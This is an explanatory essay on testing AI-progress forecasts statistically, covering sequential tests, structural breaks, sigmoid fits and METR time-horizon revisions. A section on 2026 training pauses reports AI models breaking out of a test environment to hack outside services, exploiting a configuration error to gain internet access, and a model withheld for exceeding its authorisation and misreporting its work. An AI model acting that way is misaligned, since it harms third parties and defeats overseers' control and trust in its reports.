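### Checking the results before the period ends

Most people will check a forecast for 2030 before 2030. But ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst chose the date of the test without looking at the results. Someone who runs a 5% test after each new batch of outcomes, and stops at the first rejection, has a more than 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of checks, for equally spaced checks and a roughly normal test statistic.

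| Number of checks | Chance of rejecting a correct forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. The analyst takes one forecast as the null hypothesis and a rival as the alternative. The ratio starts at 1. The null forecast assigns probability p to the next event, and the rival assigns it r. The analyst then multiplies the ratio by r/p if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

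If the null forecast is right, the average of that factor is p × r/p + (1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − p) = r + (1 − r) = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20, and the chance of ever getting there is h. They then finish with at least 20h dollars on average. Fair games can't raise that average above $1, so h can't exceed 1/20. By the same argument, if the null forecast is right, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, for any α. This result is called Ville's inequality.

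The analyst can therefore check after every outcome, for as long as they like, and reject the null forecast at the 5% level if the ratio reaches 20. The rival forecast doesn't have to be right. If it is bad, the ratio will usually fall, and the analyst won't reject the null forecast.

The argument holds only if both forecasters state their probability for each event before it resolves, and if the null forecaster's probability takes account of everything that has happened so far. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, let the rival's forecast depend only on earlier observations. If forecasters keep updating, dependence between milestones doesn't invalidate the comparison, because each new probability reflects the earlier outcomes.

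The tournament didn't meet this condition. Its ratio of 65 is well above 20, but participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Nobody asked the superforecasters for a new probability of an olympiad gold after AI had beaten their expectations on the benchmarks. Without updates, the guarantee holds only if the questions were independent.

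Being free to stop at any time also reduces the test's power somewhat. With the 50% forecast as the null and the 70% forecast as the rival, each arrival multiplies the ratio by 1.4 and each miss multiplies it by 0.6. Fifteen arrivals out of twenty give a ratio of 12, which is below the threshold of 20, so the analyst doesn't reject the 50% forecast, although the ordinary test would. Sixteen arrivals give a ratio of 28, which is enough to reject it, as are nine arrivals in a row from the start. If the 70% forecast is right, the ratio takes just under forty milestones on average to reach 20.

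The statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging forecasters in this step-by-step way in 1984. He called the approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential", and argued that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts someone made and the outcomes that followed, not on what they would have said if events had gone differently. This suits human forecasters, who can't supply thousands of simulated futures.

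### Sequential tests without an exact model

An analyst can run a sequential test without a rival forecast. Arnold and colleagues use e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The running likelihood ratio is one example. A calibrated forecast should produce evenly spread quantile levels u, so the analyst tests calibration by betting against that even spread. For instance, multiplying the running e-value by 2u after each outcome is a bet that outcomes will tend to be higher than forecast. The factor 2u averages 1 for a calibrated forecast because u averages 0.5.

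The four AI questions show why the analyst has to choose the bet beforehand. The superforecasters' values of u, which measures how far progress exceeded expectations, were roughly 0.91, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.98. A bet that multiplies the stake by 2u on each question turns $1 into about $10.50, which isn't enough to reject their forecasts even if the questions were independent. A more aggressive bet, 5u⁴, also averages 1 for a calibrated forecast, but it turns $1 into about $116. An analyst who chose between such bets after seeing the results could reject almost any forecast. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes a solution in which the analyst re-estimates the shape of the bet before each outcome, using only earlier outcomes.

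Sequential tests can also detect errors that later cancel out. Arnold and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, an ordinary p-value calculated at that point is invalid, because the data determined when she ran the test. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half, and the model will look unbiased over the whole year. An AI forecast that was too slow in one year and too fast in the next could also pass a test run only at the end.

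Overlapping forecasts need a higher threshold. Forecasters who look k steps ahead issue several forecasts before learning the result of the first. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* gives the threshold as e × log(k)/α, where e is about 2.718. Someone who makes a new one-year forecast every quarter has k = 4, so at the 5% level the threshold rises from 20 to 75.

Rejecting a forecaster's exact probabilities doesn't show that a rival is better, because both may be wrong. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, build e-values from differences in proper scores, with no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Their null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that hardly anyone believes this about two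 unrelated forecasters, so rejecting it shows only that the second was better at some point. They test which forecaster is better on average, and give a range for the average difference in score that stays valid however often the analyst checks the results. Their main method requires a bounded score, such as the Brier score.

A sequential comparison of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds covered 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. It took about 10,000 games for the estimated range of the difference in their scores to settle in the bookmakers' favor. Two good forecasters may differ very little, and AI forecasters are unlikely ever to have 10,000 resolved milestones. Sequential methods let researchers check results early without invalidating the comparison, but they can't make up for a shortage of outcomes.

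### Questions that resolve early

Comparing forecasts early causes another problem when questions have the form "Will this happen by 2030?" Such a question can resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030. The questions that resolve first will therefore tend to be those on which progress was fast.

Scoring only the questions that have resolved can make an accurate forecaster look too cautious, because a milestone can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty milestones a 50% chance of arriving within five years, spread evenly at 10% a year. After two years, four have arrived and sixteen are still open. All four resolved questions have resolved yes, so a rival who gave each milestone 90%, or 18% a year, looks much better than the forecaster who was right.

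| Questions the analyst includes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Only the four that resolved | 10.5 to 1 for the rival |
| All twenty | 3.4 to 1 against the rival |

The first row is 1.8⁴, because the rival gave each of the four milestones that arrived 1.8 times the probability the first forecaster did. The second row also includes the sixteen milestones still open after two years. The rival gave each milestone a 64% chance of still being open then, and the first forecaster gave it 80%, so each open milestone multiplies the ratio by 0.8. Together, the sixteen are enough to reverse the result in favor of the first forecaster.

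This calculation requires a probability for each year. If forecasters gave only one probability for the final deadline, the analyst must either assume how it was spread over time or wait and compare the forecasters only on questions whose deadlines have passed.

The tournament's olympiad result may have this bias. Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold, so the question resolved by mid-2025 only because AI succeeded. Otherwise it would still have been open and probably wouldn't have been among the 38. A "not yet" result would have favoured the superforecasters slightly, by 1.07 to 1, since they gave it a probability of 97.7% and the experts gave it 91.4%. Success favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1. An analyst who counts the question only when AI succeeds always leaves out the superforecasters' small gain. Without the olympiad question, the ratio of 65 falls to about 17.

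A later tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. That difference is fair, because a yes would be much more surprising. But a yes could come at any time, while a no can't be confirmed until 2030, so anyone keeping a running score should give the superforecasters credit for each year that passes without a yes.

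### The 2026 expert panel

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent survey from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was how long METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

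On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than seven months before the deadline, the record had passed the public's median forecast and was within 10% of the experts'.

The experts and superforecasters had forecast roughly what they would have got by extrapolating a simple trend. If the record doubled every 207 days, METR's original seven-month rate for 50% horizons, it would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.5 hours on 31 December. At METR's faster rate of 131 days, it would reach 5.8 hours. If the trend is restarted from the Mythos result, it reaches about 6.9 hours by the end of the year even at the 207-day rate. The median forecasts were therefore probably too low, although a new record is a poor starting point for a trend because measurement error may have inflated it.

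The likely outcome has not yet been resolved, and the evidence so far is modest, because even a well-calibrated forecast has about a 50% chance of its median being exceeded. The result also barely separates the three groups, because their medians are so close that a final value far above all of them would count against each in much the same way.

The survey stayed open for three days after METR published the Mythos result, so some of the last respondents may have known about it when they answered. An analyst with the individual answers could avoid this problem by using only those submitted before 8 May.

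Even when forecasts are for a fixed date, errors in one direction can be detected earlier. A record can rise during the year but can't fall, so observers may find out in May that a year-end forecast was too low, but they can't be sure until December that one was too high. If analysts publish only the conclusions they can already draw, then for most of every year AI forecasters will look too cautious.

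The panel was also asked when an AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, which should separate the groups better. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster by the end of 2028, and the median member of the public by the end of 2037. An eight-hour result in 2027 would immediately favour the superforecasters over the experts, and both over the public. No such result by the end of 2028 would favour the experts over the superforecasters, but an analyst would notice this only by also counting milestones that haven't happened.

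## When the pace or the conditions of progress change

An analyst can fairly test a full probability distribution even if the pace of progress changes, because a good forecaster would have allowed for that. But a forecast of four new records a year for three years assumes that the rate stays constant. A range estimated from a trend's past errors assumes that the variance of the errors stays the same. Trusting a method because it did well in walk-forward testing assumes that past errors are a guide to future ones. These assumptions fail if progress is non-stationary, meaning its rate or variability changes over time.

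### Counts when the rate changes

Suppose a forecaster expects four records a year for three years, twelve in total, with Poisson counts. The forecast is right in the first year, but then the true rate doubles to eight a year, which raises the expected total to twenty. The forecast gives only a 2% chance of twenty or more records, so the number test rejects the forecast if the total is that high. But the actual total will often be below twenty, so the test detects the change only 53% of the time.

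Rejecting a forecast also doesn't show that the pace changed. Suppose four records come in the first year and eight in each of the next two. At a constant rate of about 6.7 a year, four or fewer of the twenty records would still come in the first year 15% of the time. The analyst therefore can't rule out that the forecast was too low from the start.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects eight records in each of two periods, but two occur in the first and fourteen in the second.

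| | Expected | Observed | Chance of a count at least this extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 8 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Second period | 8 | 14 | 3.4% |
| Both together | 16 | 16 | Over 50% |

The total matches the forecast exactly. The count in the first period alone would be enough to reject the forecast at the 2.5% threshold for each tail, and the count in the second would come close. To detect this kind of error, the analyst can compare the two periods. If the rate was constant, each of the sixteen records was equally likely to fall in either period, and a split at least as uneven as two and fourteen has a probability of 0.4%. This calculation is valid only if the analyst chose the boundary between the periods before seeing the counts.

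### Evidence for a break in 2024

A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a trend change. To look for one, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits two connected straight lines to the capability scores of frontier models and estimates from the data where they meet. The best fit puts the break in April 2024. The slope is 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, an acceleration of 1.95 times. The researchers had set a threshold of 2 times for counting an acceleration as detected, so the estimate from the real data falls just short. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to about 1.7 times.

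The near miss is little evidence against an acceleration. Even if the pace had exactly doubled, an unbiased estimate of the ratio of the new pace to the old would fall below 2 about half the time.

The researchers also tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration. They simulated a history in which model capabilities rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then rose faster, for example at twice the rate. They generated benchmark scores from these capabilities, added random noise, and kept each model's results on only a quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores, fitted the two lines, and checked whether the ratio of the slopes exceeded the threshold.

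With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

When the invented history contained no acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, it would be only 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration when there was one as when there wasn't. Someone who had put the chance of an acceleration at 20% would then raise it to only about 40% after such a report. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

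The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same statistical approach as the capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but on a different scale. Epoch AI found that frontier progress on the index rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The capability scores also date the change to April, but they share much of their data with the index, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

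A common explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI later reported that the index's frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

However, the break in April came five months before those releases. By Epoch's scores, models without reasoning already seemed to be improving faster. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points from there to GPT-4.5 a year later. The flat first year may partly reflect measurement error, because GPT-4's score of 126.2 has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4 was also far ahead of other models when it appeared, so progress measured from it would look slow at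 first.

The acceleration did not simply follow the supply of computing power either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Developers may have needed time to put the earlier chips to use, but a forecaster who watched only chip sales could have expected progress in capabilities to slow.

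Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends by how well they predict later data. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They used walk-forward tests with an expanding window and chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each window ended. They repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for every day, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

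Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the Epoch index, METR's time horizons and a combined index of maths benchmarks. Reasoning models showed a sudden jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may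 not extend to other kinds of work.

This comparison still relies partly on hindsight. The earliest cutoff in the index data was June 2024, before any reasoning models had been released, so nobody could have fitted a separate trend to them then. The test shows that splitting the models this way describes recent progress well, but it does not show that a forecaster in early 2024 could have predicted the change.

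### The cost of searching for a break date

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the break date in advance. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the one with the largest change has many chances to find a change produced by luck.

Suppose an analyst tests for one change in the average rate of progress over a long record. If the analyst chooses the date beforehand, a 5% test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 40% if the analyst tries every date in the middle 70% of the record and applies the same threshold to the date with the strongest evidence of a change. The economist Donald Andrews published corrected thresholds for this kind of search in 1993. For a single change in an average, they require a difference of about three standard errors instead of two.

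A higher threshold makes the test less likely to detect a real change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at a date named in advance, an analyst needs enough data for the true difference to equal 2.8 standard errors. With the higher threshold, the same chance at that date requires about 3.8 standard errors, which takes about 1.8 times as much data. The exact thresholds are different for a change in a trend's slope, but raising them also makes a real change harder to detect.

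The analyst could choose the date from outside the scores, for instance by testing for a break at the release of o1-preview. The test then needs no correction for searching over dates, but only if the analyst would have chosen that event without having seen the scores speed up around it. The April 2024 date was estimated from the scores themselves, and the 1.95 ratio is reported without a p-value that accounts for the search. The stronger evidence for a break is that later models continued to improve at the faster pace.

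### The case that progress is levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February 2026, offers a different interpretation of METR's data. It fits the time horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until an inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, which would mean that progress had already begun to slow.

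The preprint acknowledges that its comparison of the sigmoid with METR's exponential curve isn't fair. The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27 and the exponential's is 340, but these errors are calculated in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors in minutes are squared, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 10% error on a two-minute one. The sigmoid therefore fits the latest models closely, and a poor fit to the early ones adds little to its error.

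A second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It treats a system's time horizon as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where the base model's ability and its reasoning ability each follow their own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The base model's fitted inflection point is in November 2024 and that of reasoning is in June 2026. On this view, exponential growth continues only while new technologies arrive to replace those that are levelling off.

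The preprint proves a simplified version of this. Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid grows roughly like eˣ, where x is time, so a product of k sigmoids grows like eᵏˣ. Each time one levels off, the growth rate falls by about one, so with two sigmoids it drops from 2 to 1 and then to 0. On a logarithmic scale, growth in this simple version can only slow down. The full model can also produce an acceleration like the one in 2024, because reasoning adds almost nothing at first and then becomes important.

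Models released since then allow a test of the simple sigmoid. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point in June 2025, so the ceiling is twice its value in that month. Claude Opus 4.5, released more than five months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's enlarged task set. Even if the curve had already reached 320 minutes in June, its ceiling would be only 10.7 hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval that extends well below that ceiling, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The change of tasks makes the comparison imperfect, but the simple sigmoid looks much too low even with this generous bound on its ceiling.

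The two-part model is harder to reject. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026, so results from AI models released before then can't show which of the two is better. Both projections were probably too low in May, when the Mythos result was already far above METR's original seven-month trend.

Scores on the Epoch index also did not level off in the months after the preprint. The record rose from 156.2 in early February to 162.5 on 9 June, at least as fast as the earlier trend, although each score has a 90% interval of about three points either way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steady rise on this scale roughly corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

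METR's November update suggests that some capabilities kept growing exponentially after July, but it used a different mix of tasks, so analysts can't simply place the new results on the old curves. Epoch's comparison of eight trends can't rule out that progress is levelling off, because it didn't include a curve that levels off. Its quadratic curve could only bend upwards.

### Monitoring a trend that may have changed

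The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a test for forecast breakdown in 2009. An analyst can use it to check whether a model forecasts worse than its fit to past data suggested it would:

1. Fit the model to m past observations and calculate the average squared error of the fit.
2. Forecast the next n observations and square each error.
3. Subtract the average from step 1 from each squared forecast error. The result is called the surprise loss.
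4. Report a breakdown if the average surprise loss is further above zero than chance would explain.

Suppose the errors are independent and normal with variance σ², and the analyst fits the model only once. Each squared error then has a variance of 2σ⁴, so the average surprise loss has a variance of about 2σ⁴(1/m + 1/n). With twenty past observations and eight forecasts, its standard deviation is 0.59σ². A one-sided 5% test therefore indicates a breakdown only if the average squared error roughly doubles.

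If progress speeds up and every forecast becomes too low by σ, the breakdown test detects this about half the time. A one-sided test of the average error would detect it about three-quarters of the time, because it uses the direction of the errors, which the breakdown test discards by squaring them. The breakdown test can also detect problems that leave the average error unchanged, such as more erratic progress. But it doesn't identify the cause, which could even be that the forecaster overfitted the original model. And because it requires a fitted model, an analyst can't apply it directly to a panel of experts who state only probabilities.

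Another option is a sliding window, which fits the trend only to the most recent models. This lets the trend adapt but makes the slope less precise. In the earlier example of twelve models released one per quarter, the slope had a 95% interval of ±0.37 doublings a year. If the analyst keeps only the latest six, the interval widens to ±1.33.

The table compares forecasts for a model that comes one year after the last of twelve models. In the final column, the true rate rose from two to four doublings a year halfway through the twelve.

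| Models kept | 95% range if the pace is steady | Typical error if the pace is steady | Typical error if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.8 times either way | 0.65 doublings | 1.75 doublings |
| 6 | 6.2 times either way | 0.95 doublings | 0.95 doublings |

The short window gives a much better forecast after a large change in the rate but a worse one if the rate stayed the same. In this example, it is better only if the rate changed by more than about 0.84 doublings a year. It also makes the forecast harder to reject, because an outcome would have to differ from the forecast by more than a factor of six to fall outside the range.

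A forecaster can also build a changing pace into the model. The random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs has a fixed drift. Suppose instead that the drift changes each year by a random amount with variance Q². A change in the first year then affects every later year, so over τ years the changes add Q²(1² + 2² + … + τ²) to the variance of the forecast, which is 55Q² after five years and 385Q² after ten.

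Suppose the yearly shocks to the level and the yearly changes in drift both have a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the forecaster knows the current drift exactly. The 95% range five years ahead then extends a factor of 4.6 above and below the central forecast if the drift stays fixed, and a factor of about 190 if it changes. The wider range may reflect the real uncertainty, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The forecaster also has to estimate how much the drift varies from year to year using a record that contains perhaps one clear change of pace, so the estimate depends heavily on judgement.

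### Forecasts that apply only under a condition

The levelling-off forecast says that progress will plateau unless there is a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. If AI keeps improving quickly, a defender of the forecast can say that a breakthrough must have happened. To make the forecast testable, the forecasters would have to say beforehand what would count as such a breakthrough.

Other forecasters state their conditions more openly. Grace and colleagues asked the researchers they surveyed to forecast human-level machine intelligence on the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The AI Futures Project has made forecasts that assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns.

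Let E be a milestone and C the condition. The unconditional probability of the milestone is

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

A forecaster might give a milestone a 70% chance if a condition holds and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the condition has an 80% chance of holding, the unconditional forecast is 0.56 + 0.04, or 60%. An analyst can test the 60% forecast whether or not the condition holds, but can test the 70% forecast only if it does. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

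Voided forecasts reduce the power of a test. With twenty milestones, the earlier test of a 50% forecast had a power of 42% when the true probability was 70%. If the condition holds for only ten of them, the power falls to 15%. If all the forecasts share a condition, its failure can void them all.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

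In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, when the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold but smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

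A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed the paused training on 1 October, so the 11 days would have started on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the same restart date but places the incident on 2 September. A forecaster who sets a condition on the length of a pause would need to say which event starts the count.

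OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It never released that version, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. By then training had resumed, with the models cut off from the internet.

One company stopped part of its work for two periods totaling about 25 days. That doesn't plausibly amount to a major disruption of human scientific activity, so forecasts from surveys that assumed no such disruption can still be tested.

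Whether progress was as fast as technically feasible is more debatable. Read literally, this condition was not met, because OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and that new security measures had delayed its frontier research. The new monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the systems it monitors.

The shelved release is less clear. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. A forecaster could call holding it back a deliberate slowdown, since the company could have released it, or could say that a model which reliably stays within its authorisation wasn't yet technically feasible. Which reading fits also depends on whether the forecast was about what AI can do or about what companies release.

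The direct effect on capability trends was probably small. If OpenAI had made no progress for 25 days and no other company had set a record in that time, the longest time horizon would have ended up about 12% shorter at METR's doubling time of 131 days, or about 18% shorter at 89 days. Measurement error is much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings for Opus 4.6. On the Epoch index, 25 days of progress amounts to about one point.

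The true delay could be longer, because many research workloads stayed paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. It could also be shorter, because other companies kept working and some of OpenAI's own training continued. Even so, only a much larger interruption than the two announced pauses could explain a forecast that was too high by a factor of four.

### What a forecaster can excuse afterwards

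A forecaster who stated no conditions should not be excused because conditions changed. Accidents, regulation and voluntary pauses affect when a milestone arrives, so an unconditional probability should already account for them. A forecaster who wrongly expected no pauses made a forecasting error, even if the technical reasoning was sound.

The opposing argument is that technical progress and human decisions are different subjects. A researcher may know a lot about what training can achieve and little about how a company will respond to a security incident. A single score for both would hide that expertise, and people deciding whether to slow AI development need to know what would happen without a slowdown. Conditional forecasts are useful for this, provided that forecasters don't use the condition to excuse any late milestone.

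Testing forecasts that assume no pause takes more than dropping the periods when companies paused, because fast progress can itself cause a pause. OpenAI slowed down partly because its new model might be dangerous. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If nobody could pause, the milestone would have a 50% chance of arriving. But if companies pause in half of the fast cases and none of the slow ones, only a third of the cases without a pause are fast, and the milestone arrives in 40% of them overall.

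A forecaster who says "50% if nobody pauses" may mean the chance in a world where companies couldn't pause. The chance when companies could pause but don't may be lower, say 40%. An analyst who looks only at periods without a pause is testing the 40%, and would tend to conclude that the forecaster was too optimistic. Forecasters therefore need to say which of the two chances they mean, and only the second can be tested directly.

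Forecasters also need to define precisely any condition they attach to a forecast. A forecaster could void a forecast if companies with more than half of the world's frontier training capacity suspend training for at least 90 days in a year, and name someone to judge whether this has happened. OpenAI's pauses were too short to meet that standard. Alternatively, the forecaster could extend the deadline by the length of any qualifying pause. If both of OpenAI's pauses qualified, a forecast for 31 December 2026 would resolve on 25 January 2027.

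## When the measuring instrument changes

A forecast can fail because the measurement changed, even if progress keeps a steady pace and every stated condition holds. Analysts can only infer an AI system's ability from its score, which also depends on the benchmark version, the software around the model, the computing power it may use and the rules for marking its work. A change in any of these can shift every later score in the same direction, whereas random measurement error moves scores both ways.

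### The parts of a measurement

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint by a single author, Fabricio Costa, names the parts in an equation. Slightly simplified, it is

Y = h(θ; b, v, p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score, and h is the function that turns a system's ability into a score under particular conditions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The system's ability | A developer releases a better model |
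| b, v | The benchmark and its version | The designers correct or add tasks |
| p | The prompts and software around the model | The model can keep its earlier reasoning |
| r | The computing budget for each task | The model may reason for longer |
| j | The judge or scoring procedure | Cheating counts as failure |
| ε | Random error | A second run gives a different result |

Costa uses the equation only to list what a forecaster has to specify, and doesn't estimate h. If a forecaster leaves out the version, software, budget or scoring, a surprising score doesn't show whether ability or something else differed from the forecast.

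To forecast capability from training compute, Costa collected public records on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 had compute estimates and 26 had METR time horizons, but only seven had both. The gaps are systematic. All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate and none had a time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Anyone who forecasts time horizons from compute can therefore check the relationship on only the seven systems with both, which are clustered in time.

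The results also come from few sources. Of 71 quantitative findings in the records, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard index of concentration, the findings are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks favour one kind of model, all 52 findings share that bias. Costa selected the 62 systems for this analysis, so the percentages don't describe AI evaluation as a whole.

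### Linking an old scale to a new one

When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it measured some older systems again. Costa took seven systems with horizons on both sets and fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If the slope β is 1, switching to the new tasks multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Costa's estimate of β is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a horizon that doubles on the old tasks grows by a factor of 2.3 on the new ones, and a doubling time of 165 days becomes 137 days.

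Suppose a forecaster used the old tasks to predict four doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and progress on those tasks is exactly four doublings. Measured on the new tasks, progress is 4.8 doublings. An analyst who overlooks the revision gets a p-value of 4% and rejects a forecast that was exactly right on the old tasks. Converting the forecast to the new tasks requires multiplying both the predicted growth and its standard deviation by the slope. But the slope is also uncertain, and across its confidence interval the four predicted doublings convert to between 4.1 and 5.6, or growth by a factor of 17 to 47.

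The estimate also depends heavily on which figures are used. METR published old and new horizons for seven systems, and a line through those figures has a slope of 1.26 rather than 1.206. Costa used figures saved in August, after METR had corrected an error in its analysis, which may explain the difference. In METR's figures, most of the departure from 1 comes from two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks. The horizons of the five newer systems rose by 7% to 55%, and a line through those five has a slope of 1.03, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5. The revision may therefore have changed the scale mainly for weak systems. If so, applying 1.206 to a forecast about current systems would add an error.

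Seven systems are too few to settle this. The standard error of Costa's slope is about 0.07, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least 25%. Detecting a 10% departure requires a standard error of about 0.034, roughly half the current one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many systems, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Costa's full calculation puts the required number at 31, but METR re-estimated only 14 systems when it introduced the new tasks. Fewer than 31 would be enough if the testers chose systems with a wider spread of scores.

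The choice of scale also matters. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 with scores expressed as log-odds and 1.98 with scores as logarithms. An analyst could conclude that the new benchmark merely shifts scores if using log-odds, or that it stretches them if using logarithms.

### Corrections and revised problem sets

METR's March 2026 correction changed the published horizons, although the tasks and runs stayed the same. For each system, METR fits a curve with two parameters, the 50% horizon and the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure should have chosen the values that made the observed results most probable, but it also applied a penalty proportional to the square of the steepness, which made the fitted curves too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon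 results* (2026), the penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. If an analyst extrapolated from January's figures and tested the forecast against April's, the result would partly reflect METR's mistake.

Other choices that aren't mistakes can change the results more. When METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the model, said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the horizon dropped only because a few tasks can strongly affect the estimate. For most other systems, the same change moved the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

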